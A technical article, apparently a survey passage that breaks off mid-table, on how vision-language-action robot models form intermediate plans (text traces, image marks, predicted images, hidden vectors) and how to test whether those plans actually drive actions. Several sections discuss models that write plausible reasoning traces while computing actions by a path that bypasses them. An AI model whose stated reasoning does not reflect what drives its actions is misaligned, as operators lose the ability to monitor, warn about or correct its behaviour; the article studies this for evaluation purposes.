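# Planning representations in vision-language-action models: what intermediate plans encode and how to test whether they drive the robot's actions

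## How a vision-language-action model works and where a plan sits in it

A vision-language-action model (VLA model) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into the movements of a robot or a vehicle. Given a picture of a kitchen counter and the words "put the bowl in the drawer", it outputs numbers that a motor controller can follow, such as how far to move the gripper forward and down and whether to close it. Engineers build these models on top of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, so that the robot has some knowledge of bowls and drawers before anyone shows it how to handle them.

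Many VLA models now produce a plan after receiving the camera image and before outputting a movement. A plan is any intermediate output meant to determine what the robot does next. It may be a few lines of text, positions marked on the camera image, a predicted image of the scene a few seconds later, or a vector of numbers that no one can read directly. A text plan is called a reasoning trace or an embodied chain of thought.

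An operator may hope to use a readable plan to understand a failure, to stop the robot before it makes a mistake, or to correct what it is about to do. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that failed to pick up a screwdriver. The arm went for a hammer instead, probably because its written reasoning trace had labelled the hammer as the screwdriver. The model writes this trace before the arm moves, so an operator might catch such an error in time to stop the arm. The trace can also be edited. In the paper, a person could interrupt a run once with a remark in plain English, ChatGPT rewrote the trace to fit the remark, and the run continued from the new trace. But the paper also notes that the model could produce a plan and then deviate from it when choosing the action. The plan then fails for all three uses, and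 whether this happens depends a good deal on how the plan connects to the rest of the network.

### From pictures to movements

The largest part of a VLA model is the backbone, a vision-language model already trained on images and text. A vision encoder cuts each camera image into patches and converts them into vectors. The words of the instruction also become vectors, and the backbone processes both together. Most designs add the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. A smaller component, the action head (also called the "action expert"), reads the backbone's internal vectors and outputs the movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a backbone of 4 billion parameters and an action head of 860 million.

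The head predicts a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, all at once. In π0.7, a chunk has 50 steps, or one second of movement on a robot that takes 50 commands per second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, then switches to a newer chunk that the model has computed from more recent images.

Training is mostly imitation. People steer the robot through a task by remote control, many times over, and the recordings store what the cameras showed and how the robot moved at each moment. The training procedure then adjusts the network to make the recorded movements more probable:

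maximise the average of log π(a | o) over the recordings

Here π is the policy (the network seen as a probability distribution over actions), a is the recorded action chunk, and o is the observation, which consists of the images, the robot's state and, to keep the formulas short, the instruction. The recordings need not all be good. Ai and colleagues also use failed episodes and runs by earlier models, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes, and at run time they prompt for a fast run without mistakes. The objective contains no term for the reasons behind an action, so a network scores well by reproducing the recorded movement, whatever internal computation produces it.

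There are two common ways to get movements out of the head. The first is to predict actions as tokens, the units in which language models read and write text. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) recounts that early VLA models did this by reusing the output machinery of language models. They divide the range of each dimension of movement into 256 bins and give each bin its own token. OpenVLA, the open-source model on which Zawalski and colleagues built, emits seven such tokens per time step. Training is then ordinary next-token prediction. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) points out that simple binning creates many redundant tokens and slows down both training and use, which is why later tokenizers such as FAST compress a whole chunk first. Action tokens are convenient for planning because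 text and movement share a single stream, so a trace can be placed directly before the action tokens.

Newer models more often use flow matching, which produces the numbers of the chunk directly. The head starts from random noise in the shape of a chunk and transforms it into a usable movement in a few steps. Training mixes a recorded chunk a with a noise sample ε as x = (1 − t)ε + ta, for some t between 0 and 1, and teaches the head to predict the direction a − ε from the noise to the recording. At run time the head follows its predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1; π0.7 takes five steps. Starting from noise is useful because people do the same thing in different ways. If half the demonstrators take the bowl by its left rim and half by its right, a head that outputs the average will reach for the middle of the bowl, whereas different noise samples can lead to either rim. π0.7 combines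 the two methods by training its backbone on FAST tokens while a flow-matching head reads the backbone's activations. The training signal from the head does not flow back into the backbone. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the random noise with the robot's recently executed actions, which gives the head another source of information besides the images.

### Three ways to connect a plan to the actions

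Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-OS*, sort VLA models by how planning and acting fit together, and they built a family of models with the same backbone in each arrangement. This makes their designs a good reference, so the descriptions below use their names for the arrangements.

An ActionOnly model has no plan. Given the images and the instruction "put the bowl in the drawer", it outputs action chunks that make the arm reach for the bowl, grip it, carry it and let go. It never outputs anything that a person could read as an intention.

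An Integrated model plans and acts within one network. Its planning head shares a backbone with the action head and can be used in two ways. In implicit planning, the planning head is used only during training. The network learns to predict a plan step, such as "grasp the bowl by the rim", as well as the movement, and this is meant to improve the backbone. At run time the planning head is off, and the robot acts without generating a plan. *VLAFlow* (2026) uses its auxiliary training tasks the same way, and they don't slow the deployed model because it generates no text. In explicit planning, the model generates the whole plan before the action (approach the bowl, grasp it, move to the drawer, release; current step: approach; movement: left). This is slow because the plan adds many tokens. Zawalski and colleagues report 350 tokens per time step for their model, compared with 7 without the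 plan, and in VLA-OS the plan takes roughly 2,000 tokens for 8 action tokens.

In a Hierarchical model, a planner network outputs a plan such as "pick up the bowl", perhaps with a picture of the gripper closed around the rim, and a separate action network takes this as an input. π0.7 is Hierarchical in use because one model writes the current subtask, another generates pictures of the desired near future, and the main model acts on both. Commercial robots also use this arrangement. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* describes an action model and a reasoning model that serves as a higher-level control system. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the successor in November 2026. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that the successor has the same division of labour at two Mercedes-Benz plants, where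 a reasoning model follows the workflow and an action model moves arms and hands. It also reports that the robots sort loose parts into trays with 96% success.

(Gao and colleagues list a fourth type, PlanningOnly, in which a language model calls ready-made skills and there is no action head to train along with it. They leave it out of their experiments. It has not died out, though: *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry to a robotics challenge, gives 14 of its tasks to an agent built on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, in much this spirit.)

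The input to the action head varies from case to case. In the VLA-OS family, it includes keys and values, which are the vectors that one part of a transformer makes available for other parts to read.

| Paradigm | What the action head receives |
|---|---|
| ActionOnly | keys and values from every layer of the backbone, which has read the images and the instruction; the robot's state; the action chunk in progress |
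| Integrated, implicit | the same as ActionOnly; nothing from the planning head |
| Integrated, explicit | the same as ActionOnly, plus keys and values from every layer of the planning head; no raw images |
| Hierarchical | the raw camera images; the robot's state; the finished plan in encoded form; keys and values from the planner's backbone, plus image and language features from other frozen networks; the action chunk in progress |

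Gao and colleagues define the Hierarchical paradigm, in the last row, as two models with no connection or gradient between them, yet in their implementation the action network reads the planner's internal vectors. The models are separate only in that the training signal does not pass back from the action network to the planner. Models that emit actions as tokens, such as that of Zawalski and colleagues, need no separate action head. Each action token can draw on the image, the instruction and the trace, which all come earlier in the stream.

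### The path around the plan

Write z for the plan. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, who study driving models, express a policy with a reasoning trace as

π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) · π(z | o)

From right to left: the model produces a plan given the observation, and then an action given the plan and the observation. The equation is the chain rule of probability. It therefore holds for any model that outputs a plan and an action, and it offers no assurance about any of them. The interesting part is the factor π(a | z, o), where the observation stands next to the plan. A network is free to end up with

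π(a | z, o) = π(a | o) for every z

i.e. with an action that depends on the images alone. Suppose the model reaches for the bowl with probability 0.9 when the trace reads "pick up the bowl". If someone replaces the trace with "leave the bowl and close the drawer" and the probability drops to 0.05, the plan is at work. If it stays at 0.9, the plan is decoration. Intermediate cases are possible, and probably common: the text might determine which object the arm approaches while the image alone determines the grip.

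Training only partly pushes the network to use the plan. The logarithm of the product above is a sum, log π(a | z, o) + log π(z | o), so the network can learn separately to write good plans and to make good movements. It benefits from reading z only where z contains information about the movement that is harder to get from o. Pictures of the near future sometimes provide such information. Ai and colleagues found that their model trains significantly faster with these pictures, because it then only has to work out which movement leads from the present picture to the future one. They supply the pictures in only a quarter of the training examples, so the model also learns to act without them.

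The situation is less clear for text because of how it is produced. The recorded demonstrations contain no traces, so Zawalski and colleagues generated them afterwards. Software derived lines such as "move left" from the direction the robot took over the next four time steps, and a Gemini language model then wrote a plan and short justifications to match. A "move left" line carries information about the coming action, so using it can help a network predict that action. But a different model wrote the justifications after the movement was known, so in the training data they did not cause the movement.

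Training data can also make words redundant. If a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, Ai and colleagues write, a model trained on those recordings will often ignore language there and copy the habit. For example, if every recording with a bowl beside an open drawer ends with the bowl in the drawer, the model can choose the action from the image alone, and neither the instruction nor a written plan adds anything. They tested this by asking robots to reverse a habit, putting rubbish in the bin for dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin, and π0.7 did significantly better than its predecessors. The test concerned instructions, but π0.7 receives the text of its plan through the same prompt. The tendency to ignore words therefore varies with the model and the data, so researchers have to measure it for the model they are studying.

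A policy could be designed so that the action depends on the plan alone, π(a | z). Foutter and colleagues treat a chain of this kind, in which each stage depends only on the stage before it, as the strict ideal of a faithful policy. The plan must then contain everything the movement requires. Ai and colleagues note that the subtask "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. Similarly, "put the bowl in the drawer" does not give the distance to the bowl, so a designer who wants the arm to reach it will also give the action network camera images.

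Using separate networks for planning and action does not force the actions to depend on the plan if the action network can also see the scene. In VLA-OS, the Hierarchical action network receives the raw images and the planner's internal vectors, so the observation reaches it by at least two routes that bypass the plan. If anything, it has more access to the scene outside the plan than the explicit Integrated model's action head, which gets the scene only through the backbone and the planning head. In π0.7, the action model receives the current camera images with every call, together with the latest subtask and the latest goal picture. A goal picture may be used for about four seconds before it is replaced, and on the faster robots the model produces some eight to thirteen new action chunks in that time. If the bowl slips during those seconds, the new camera images show the change while the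 plan stays the same.

Gao and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage. They show a case in which the Hierarchical model recovers from small errors in its plan, while the explicit Integrated model, with the same planning errors, does not. However, the connection that allows this recovery also allows the robot to ignore a good plan, and a diagram of the architecture doesn't show which will happen.

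Watching the robot also cannot establish whether the plan drives its actions. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a written plan and its physical outcome the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap", and attributes most task failures to action generation that does not carry out the plan. But an action head that drops the bowl may still have used the plan "grasp the bowl" and executed it badly. Zawalski and colleagues report that traces often correlate strongly with the executed actions, but this does not show that the traces influence the actions. If the bowl is on the left, the image alone may produce both a trace that reads "move left" and an arm movement to the left. Testing for influence requires an intervention that changes the plan, keeps the image fixed, and checks whether the movement changes.

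### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is true

Two questions about a plan are easy to run together. Does it improve the robot's performance? And does it reflect the process that produced the action? Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if the answer to the former is yes, and faithful if the answer to the latter is yes. All four combinations can occur. With the bowl:

| | Faithful | Not faithful |
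|---|---|---|
| Functional | The trace reads "the bowl is upside down, turn it first". The arm turns the bowl because of this line, and succeeds more often than without it. | Learning to write traces has given the backbone a better grasp of where drawer handles are. Success goes up, but the arm would move the same way whatever the trace contained. |
| Not functional | The trace labels a plate as the bowl, and for that reason the arm puts the plate in the drawer. | The trace describes an open drawer that is in fact shut. The arm proceeds from the image, exactly as well or badly as it would have without a trace. |

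An operator who cares only whether the robot puts bowls in drawers will be content with the top row, where the task succeeds. One who wants explanation, warning or correction needs the left column, where the plan drives the actions. Even the lower left cell is useful, since a trace that faithfully contains the mistake gives someone a chance to catch it. The upper right cell is easy to mistake for the upper left, because the robot succeeds and its traces read well. Neither readable traces nor higher success rates after developers add reasoning show that the robot acts on the traces. In implicit planning, for example, the plan can help during training even though no plan exists at run time.

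Foutter and colleagues illustrate faithfulness with a fallen tree that blocks a car's lane. The trace describes the adjacent lane as clear and the centreline as dashed, and the car changes lanes. They argue that if these reasons determined the lane change, the car should continue straight once the tree is removed. This requirement is fair, but meeting it does not show that the trace determines the action, because a policy that steers from the image without using its trace would also continue straight. Any check that tests only whether trace and action are consistent has the same limit. As Foutter and colleagues point out, a policy can generate entirely consistent traces while computing its actions along a path that bypasses them.

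### Two yardsticks and an order of tests

Most experiments on robot arms report success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, each with an instruction in words. The suites Spatial, Object, Goal and Long have ten tasks apiece and 50 demonstrations per task, and Long contains the tasks with many steps. LIBERO-Plus adds disturbances to test whether a model that has learned on the standard scenes still copes. Driving studies more often report the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the path a model predicts and the path an expert driver took:

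ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖aₖ − a*ₖ‖, summed over the waypoints k = 1 to T

where aₖ is the predicted position and a*ₖ the expert's. If three predicted waypoints lie 0, 0.5 and 1 metre off, the ADE is 0.5 metres. Lower is better, though a low value means only that the car stays close to one recorded path, and another path might have been just as safe. Both yardsticks measure performance. They bear on whether reasoning is functional, and to learn anything about faithfulness one has to combine them with some change to the plan.

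The first step in deciding whether to trust a particular model's plan is to identify what the plan consists of, since a sentence and a hidden vector call for different tests. The next is to compare plan types with the backbone and data held fixed, because otherwise any gain might come from a larger network. Removing the plan at run time then tests whether the robot needs it, and editing the plan tests whether the movement follows it. Driving models, which write long justifications, deserve their own removal test. Scoring whether observation, reasoning and action agree takes less effort than intervening and catches different faults. If the outputs don't settle the question, one can search the network's internal activations for the plan. It makes sense to use the plan to monitor a machine in operation only after these steps.

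## What the plans contain: text, image marks, predicted images and hidden vectors

To find the plan in an unfamiliar model, one can start with what it outputs between reading the camera images and moving the arm. Sentences are a text plan. Position codes such as "loc_471" mark places on the image, and some models generate a whole picture. A model with no readable output may still have a latent plan, made up of vectors that it computes for the action head and never decodes. Models can also mix these types. *dVLA* (2025) describes one that puts a predicted picture and lines of reasoning into a single token stream, directly before the action tokens.

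In an example from Gao and colleagues, a robot arm has to open the top drawer of a cabinet, with a bowl and a plate also in view. The arm still has to move left to line up with the handle. The table gives the plan for that moment in all four types, to show how much a plan's content depends on its format. The text is a shortened version of theirs, and the marks are calculated from its coordinates. The last two rows describe what plans of those types would contain.

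| Plan type | The plan for this moment | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Subtask: locate and grasp the drawer handle. Move: left. Reason: this aligns the gripper with the handle. Gripper: 16 pixel positions from (167, 102) to (143, 102). | The distance to the handle, the angle of the wrist, the force of the pull |
| Image marks | Gripper path: token 471 six times, 470 four times, 469 four times, 468 twice. Bowl: corners at tokens 590 and 723. A patch of tokens on the handle. | The reason for the movement, the later steps, depth, the wrist, and any shift within a 7-pixel square |
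| Predicted image | The same view a moment later, with the gripper further left | The path to that position, the reason, the force, and everything after that moment |
| Latent | Six vectors, say, or a list of 16 numbers | Possibly nothing, but nobody can tell by looking |

### Text

The embodied chain of thought that Zawalski and colleagues introduced in 2024 has six fields, ordered from general to specific. The model restates the task (TASK), lists the steps (PLAN), picks the current one (SUBTASK) and names a direction of movement (MOVE). It then writes the pixel position of the gripper (GRIPPER) and the name and bounding box of every object in view (OBJECTS). The coordinates are meant to make the network attend closely to the image. Every field is a string, so the language model's ordinary tokenizer can handle it. Gao and colleagues use eight fields, with separate entries for the reasons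 behind the subtask and the move. Because a "text plan" of this kind includes coordinates, a test that edits only the sentences leaves the plan's spatial information in place.

Software and a Gemini model wrote the movement lines, plans and reasons after the demonstrations. The software chose from 729 movement templates. The pipeline of Zawalski and colleagues also used several other networks. A vision-language model described each scene for Gemini and for a detector called Grounding DINO, which drew boxes around the objects that matched the description. Two more vision models located the gripper in the image. Labelling 2.5 million time steps took seven days. Human annotation on that scale would be impractical, but errors from one network can carry into the next.

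Gao and colleagues built a similar pipeline, but Gemini's first plans for the same task varied considerably in wording, and in long tasks such as furniture assembly they often failed to match what the robot had done. The researchers therefore had Gemini or a human expert write one description and one list of steps per task, and Gemini then rewrote the step-by-step reasoning to fit. This gives cleaner labels, but it also makes the PLAN field practically the same in every recording of a task, so the field adds little to the instruction. The information specific to the moment is in the subtask, the move and the coordinates. If a tester rewrites the list of steps and sees no effect, the reason may be that this field carried almost no information during training.

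Long traces are slow to generate. Zawalski and colleagues save time by keeping the upper fields fixed for several steps, since a transformer processes existing tokens much faster than it generates new ones. In another version, one copy of the model keeps updating the upper fields while a second copy uses the latest available text to choose the move and the action. With either method, the subtask shown on the screen may be several steps old.

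Words are also a poor medium for layout. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch*, tested planning on grid-world puzzles rather than on a robot. Models that reasoned about a maze in text could get its walls and passages wrong after turning the picture into words. Even after fine-tuning on such tasks, a text-based model found an exact shortest path in 60.9% of mazes, compared with 96.3% for the paper's proposed model, which keeps the image and updates a hidden state after each move. The two models also differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the use of text. Opening a drawer also depends much less on this kind of layout than solving a maze does.

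Text has the advantage that anyone can read and change it. *X-Planner*, a September 2026 report from the company X Square Robot, makes this easier by using a fixed structure in JSON, a common data format. During a task, the planner lists the current event and the next one, the progress so far, whether to continue, and whether something has gone wrong. An event is a stretch of behaviour, such as reaching or grasping, that ends when the behaviour changes. A person or another program can edit the plan before it reaches the action model. To label errors, the team marked when people had taken over from the robot and added demonstrations in which people deliberately acted out failures. The planner's end marker corresponds to the last frame of a recording, so it does not mean that the task succeeded.

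### Marks on the image

Gao and colleagues divide an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 bins and give each bin its own location token, numbered from the top left. Counting from zero, token i lies in

row = ⌊i / 32⌋, column = i mod 32

Token 471, for instance, is in row 14 and column 23, and tokens 470, 469 and 468 are each one bin, or 7 pixels, further left. Two tokens for opposite corners define the box around an object, a sequence of tokens defines the gripper's path, and a set of neighbouring tokens marks the affordance, the region where the gripper should take hold. In their example of putting cream cheese and butter in a basket, the affordance is a three-by-three square of bins inside the box around the cream cheese (tokens 354 to 356, 386 to 388 and 418 to 420), and the gripper path starts at its centre. Including the boxes for eight objects, the plan needs about forty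 location tokens, plus the objects' names.

In simulation, labelling takes little extra work because the simulator records which pixels belong to which object. The labelling software identifies the target as the object whose bounding box moves or changes size during the task. A segmentation model then outlines that object, and the software marks the part nearest the gripper. The affordance label therefore records where the demonstrator gripped the object, so a mug gripped by the rim is marked there even if it has a usable handle.

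Real recordings take more work to label. *RoboInter1.5* (2026) describes a dataset of over 230,000 episodes in 571 scenes, with more than ten types of annotation. For comparison, it lists 60,000 episodes in 12 scenes for the dataset of Zawalski and colleagues and 10,000 episodes for that of Gao and colleagues, both labeled entirely automatically. For RoboInter1.5, annotators cut each video into clips, assign each clip one of 15 basic skills, such as a grasp, and mark the frame in which the gripper touches the object. ChatGPT drafts the descriptions. A segmentation model tracks the object through the video, and people review the result. Many of the other annotations are derived from these labels. The gripper's position in the contact frame gives the place to grasp, and the object's position at the end of the subtask gives the place to put it.

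The set also contains the gripper's 3D position and orientation at the moment of contact, which supply the depth and wrist angle that marks on a flat image lack. Users can combine the annotations they need into a "flexible chain of thought" and give them to the action model as text or visual prompts.

Even with better labels, the marks that planners predict at run time are unreliable. *RoboInter1.5* counts a predicted region as correct if its overlap with the true region exceeds 10% of the two regions' combined area, which is lenient. By this measure, a general-purpose Qwen model with 7 billion parameters placed the grasp region correctly in 14.7% of cases. A model of the same size trained on the new data reached 37.8%, and the best planner reached 46.3%. The same three models scored 51.2%, 75.1% and 82.9% at locating objects. So even a specialised planner often locates an object correctly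 but marks the wrong part of it to grasp.

An operator can check a plan made of image marks at a glance by drawing it over the camera image, and can correct it by moving a box or a path. But the marks don't show why the model chose them. If the path leads to the plate instead of the bowl, the operator can see the error but can't tell whether the model mistook the plate for the bowl or misread the instruction.

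### Predicted images

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-VLA*, use a picture of the near future as the plan. The model works in two stages:

ŝₜ₊ₙ ~ P(sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ, l)

(âₜ, …, âₜ₊ₘ) ~ P(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₘ | sₜ, l, ŝₜ₊ₙ)

Here sₜ is the current image, l is the instruction, and ŝₜ₊ₙ is a generated image of the scene n frames later. The second stage produces a chunk of actions intended to reach that scene. The second line also includes the current image, so this model too can produce actions without using its plan.

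The target images need no annotation, since the frame n steps later is already in the recording. Gao and colleagues get their goal images the same way. The first stage doesn't need robot actions either, and Fu and colleagues also train it on ordinary videos of people handling objects in kitchens and elsewhere. No other readable plan type can be learned so directly from unlabelled video. In this stage, Fu and colleagues draw n at random from a range that depends on the dataset, so an operator looking at a predicted image doesn't know exactly which moment it shows.

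A predicted image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 16 × 16 × 4 = 1,024 tokens, while a chunk of ten actions takes 70. Most of the image tokens encode a table that hasn't changed. Gao and colleagues reduce generation time by using a generator that works from coarse to fine and produces all the tokens of one resolution at once.

Generated pictures can also be wrong in ways that words cannot. In Xiao and colleagues' grid-world tests, objects appeared twice or vanished, and these mistakes carried over because the model based each new picture on the last. A robot like Fu and colleagues' takes a new camera image after every chunk, which limits how far such errors accumulate. A bad picture can still do harm within a chunk, because the action stage is trained on real future frames and not on pictures in which the drawer handle has disappeared.

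Large errors in a predicted image, such as a gripper closed around the wrong object, are easy to spot. Small errors are harder to judge, because a slight shift of the gripper may be an important part of the plan or a flaw in the generated image. Editing a predicted image is harder than reading one. Changing "left drawer" to "right drawer" in a text plan takes one word, but an edited goal image has to show the arm, the drawer and their shadows in a plausible new arrangement.

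### Draft movements

In *ACoT-VLA*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues argue that words and pictures guide actions indirectly, because they convey a goal and leave the action head to work out the motion. Their plan is a coarse reference sequence of actions. A small transformer generates it from noise by flow matching, and the action head uses it as one of its inputs to produce the final action chunk. The recorded trajectories serve as labels, so this plan needs no annotation either.

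Because the drafts are unstable early in training, Zhong and colleagues give the action head the recorded trajectory as its reference during training and switch to the model's own drafts at run time. This probably makes the head rely heavily on the draft, since the training reference is very close to the answer. That is an advantage over text, where the link between "move left" and the motor commands is much weaker. But the draft explains little. An engineer can plot it as a curve, and could in principle bend the curve to see whether the arm follows, but the draft doesn't include the name of the target object or the next step.

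Alongside the draft, a second component uses learnable queries (trained vectors that pick out relevant information from each layer of the backbone) to extract what the paper calls implicit action cues. These cues are a plan in the form of hidden vectors, and they have no labels of their own. The training objective contains only the errors of the draft and of the final movement, so the cues take whatever form reduces those errors.

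### Hidden vectors

Nobody can write down the correct value of a hidden plan, so training has to shape it by other means. The simplest method, just described, scores only the final movement. A stricter method computes a target for the plan from what happens later in the recording.

Yang and Shan (2026), in *PearlVLA*, use this second method. They first train a pair of networks on video without robot actions. An encoder looks at the scene now and 16 frames later and compresses the change into a code c of 16 numbers. A decoder F receives the present scene and the code, and predicts the later scene:

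û = F(uₜ, c)

Here uₜ and û are vectors of visual features for the present and predicted scenes, rather than images. The pair is then frozen, so later training doesn't change its weights. While the robot model trains, the encoder computes the code for the true future from the recording, and the model learns to predict that code from the present alone.

At run time the model starts with a first plan z₀ and a first code. It goes through three rounds, k = 1, 2, 3. In each round, F predicts the scene that would follow from the current code, and a small network compares this with the present scene and with the first prediction. It then computes a correction δₖ, which the model adds to the plan with a fixed weight wₖ:

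zₖ = zₖ₋₁ + wₖ δₖ

The revised plan yields the next code, and the next round begins. In the drawer example, if the first code leads to a scene where the gripper stops short of the handle, the correction should lengthen the movement. After three rounds, the action head receives z₃.

Yang and Shan also have a renderer that converts predicted scenes into pictures. They use it only to compute rewards during an additional round of training, and the robot runs without it. An engineer could presumably use it to inspect the plan, but the picture would show the scene predicted from the 16-number code. The action head takes z₃ as input, which is larger and can contain information that is not in the code. A picture of an open drawer would therefore be weak evidence that the plan is to open the drawer.

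In other models, the designers choose in advance what the hidden plan should encode. *DualCoT-VLA* (2026) trains one group of query vectors to match features from a depth-estimation network, and another group to help a frozen language model predict the written reasoning. The hidden plan then includes distances, which marks on an image lack, and some of the content of a text plan.

The main attraction of hidden vectors is speed. In *Fast-ThinkAct*, Huang, Man and colleagues (2026) replace a trace of about 250 tokens with six vectors, plus five further tokens for a path. They report that their 3-billion-parameter model has 89.3% less delay than the 7-billion-parameter version of an earlier model, ThinkAct. Compared with the ThinkAct model of the same size, it is still seven times as fast.

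### Turning vectors back into words

Huang and colleagues call their six vectors "verbalizable". The training starts with a teacher model that writes its reasoning out in full. For each situation the teacher writes five traces, and a reward, based partly on how well its planned path matches the recorded one, identifies the best trace τ⁺ and the worst trace τ⁻. A student model produces the six vectors z. A small language model, the verbalizer, reads these vectors and assigns a probability to each trace. The student then learns to minimise

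L = −log σ( β [ log (p(τ⁺ | z) / p_ref(τ⁺)) − log (p(τ⁻ | z) / p_ref(τ⁻)) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, β is 0.1, and p_ref is the probability that the verbalizer assigns to a trace without seeing the vectors. Dividing by p_ref removes whatever a language model could have guessed anyway. Suppose the vectors raise the log-probability of the good trace by 20 and that of the bad trace by 5. The bracket is then 15, and the loss is −log σ(1.5), or about 0.20. If they raise both equally, the loss is 0.69. The vectors thus have to contain something that favours the better reasoning. They don't have to contain all of it, though an earlier phase of training, in which the verbalizer learns to reproduce the good trace word for word, pushes in that direction.

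This training appears to help performance. Without this loss, the average score on three question-answering benchmarks about robot and everyday scenes falls from 52.8 to 48.5. But the words are a poor guide to the movement, because the verbalizer reads the six vectors, while the action model reads the keys and values of the five path tokens that come after them. These tokens can draw on the six vectors, but nothing ensures that they draw on the part that the verbalizer puts into words. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer can produce plausible but inaccurate descriptions. They add that this does not affect the robot's actions, because the verbalizer plays no part in choosing them. For the same reason, an operator cannot rely on the text to learn why the arm moved.

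The five path tokens may be better to inspect, because each also yields a waypoint on the image, which lets an engineer draw the planned path. The drawn path still doesn't perfectly match what the action model receives, since the waypoints come from the final layer and the action model takes its input from earlier ones.

The latent version of *X-Planner* connects its plan more closely to the action model by passing it the same hidden states from which a frozen language model reconstructs the written plan. Because the language model is frozen, the states, after a trainable projection, must present the plan's content in a form it can already use. The reconstruction score can overstate how much of the plan the states contain, because the language model predicts each word from both the states and the correct earlier words, and the objective does not subtract what those earlier words reveal. After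 "grasp the drawer", for example, "handle" is easy to guess without any plan. The company's tests on real robots used the JSON version, and it leaves a controlled comparison of the two versions to future work.

A decoder can also succeed when the rest of the network doesn't use the hidden vectors. Xiao and colleagues used puzzles to test two published models that reason with hidden vectors about images. While writing its answers, one model gave only 3.8% of its attention to those vectors, 3.5% to the image and most of the rest to text. The other stopped producing hidden vectors and used words instead. Neither model had been trained on these puzzles, and a small share of attention can still affect the answer, so the results are only a warning. They do show that a model designed to reason with hidden vectors won't necessarily use them.

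### What commercial systems emit

Developers of commercial robots publish much less about their robots' plans. Google DeepMind (2025) described Gemini Robotics 1.5 as a model that "thinks before taking action and shows its process". An earlier Google DeepMind product page says that thinking before acting makes a robot's decisions more transparent in natural language, which suggests that the plan is text. The next version came out in late July 2026, according to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026).

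Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* leaves planning to the separate reasoning model mentioned earlier. It states that the system can explain its approach while acting and that users can redirect it in everyday language. It does not specify the plan's format or what the action model receives from the reasoning model. An explanation given during a movement might be the plan itself or a description generated for the user, and an outside tester would have to find out which before drawing conclusions from it.

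Yang and Shan built one version of their system on NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, whose own action head, they report, produces 16-step action chunks by flow matching. The latent plan in that version starts from 16 query vectors that Yang and Shan added, so it is not evidence of whether NVIDIA's original model forms a plan. Zhong and colleagues list the earlier GR00T N1 under "linguistic" guidance, but that label doesn't establish that the model writes a plan, because the same group includes OpenVLA, which outputs only action tokens.

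Physical Intelligence has disclosed more about π0.7, whose plan consists of the written subtasks and goal pictures described in the previous section. A person could log, read and replace both. *RoboInter1.5* reports that the pictures enter π0.7 through the vision-language backbone, whereas RoboInter1.5's own design feeds predicted image features directly to the action head.

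## Comparing plan types and paradigms with everything else held fixed

An engineer can tell from a plan's format how to read and edit it, but not how well a robot performs with it. Published success rates don't settle that question, because the models differ in much more than their plans. On LIBERO-Long, CoT-VLA, which plans with predicted images, scores 69.0%, while OpenVLA, which has no plan, scores 53.7%. The predicted images don't necessarily explain this 15-point gap, since two models without plans differ by 25 points. π0 scores 85.2%, and its variant π0-FAST, which outputs actions as tokens, scores 60.2%.

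Gao and colleagues, who collected these figures, say that the network architecture, paradigm, plan type and training data usually vary together. In their VLA-OS study (NeurIPS 2025), they try to vary only the paradigm and the plan type.

### One backbone with interchangeable heads

All VLA-OS models start from Qwen2.5, an open language model. Gao and colleagues used versions with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, added two image encoders, and trained the combined models on 558,000 captioned images. The models had not been trained on robot data before the experiments.

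The ActionOnly model consists of this backbone and an action head, a small transformer with as many layers as the backbone. The head outputs a chunk of eight actions. On LIBERO, training minimises the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded actions, which works when the demonstrators all solve a task in much the same way. With the smallest backbone, this model reaches 66.0% on LIBERO-Long, the baseline for the comparisons below. Its average over the four LIBERO suites is 85.6%, about the same as π0-FAST. The paper also reports a lead of 4.5 points over CoT-VLA, but its average for that model doesn't match the four suite scores, and the correct lead is 1.6 points.

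Gao and colleagues then add planning heads for text, image marks and predicted images, which are also transformers with as many layers as the backbone. They keep all heads to about 5% of the backbone's parameters, or about 25 million for the smallest backbone, so that no model has an advantage from being much larger. They test the Integrated model with implicit planning, where the planning heads are off at run time, and with explicit planning. The Hierarchical model's action network has an encoder and a decoder, each with half the usual number of layers.

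The comparison is least controlled for the Hierarchical model. To save computing time, Gao and colleagues took the trained backbone and planning heads from the Integrated models and trained them further on the planning data, so the Hierarchical planner has had more training. The plan types also enter its action network through different encoders. A frozen Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, fourteen times the size of the backbone, turns text plans into sentence embeddings, while small image networks, trained with the rest of the action network, encode the marks and the predicted pictures. A sentence embedding can capture the gist of "move left to the handle", but it may well lose the fact that the gripper should go from pixel 167 to pixel 143. A poor score for text in this model could therefore be due to the encoder.

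### Success rates by plan type

The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Long in percent, with the difference from the 66.0% baseline in brackets.

| Plan | Integrated, implicit | Integrated, explicit | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 68.0 (+2.0) | 60.5 (−5.5) | 63.5 (−2.5) |
| Image marks | 71.0 (+5.0) | 52.5 (−13.5) | 69.0 (+3.0) |
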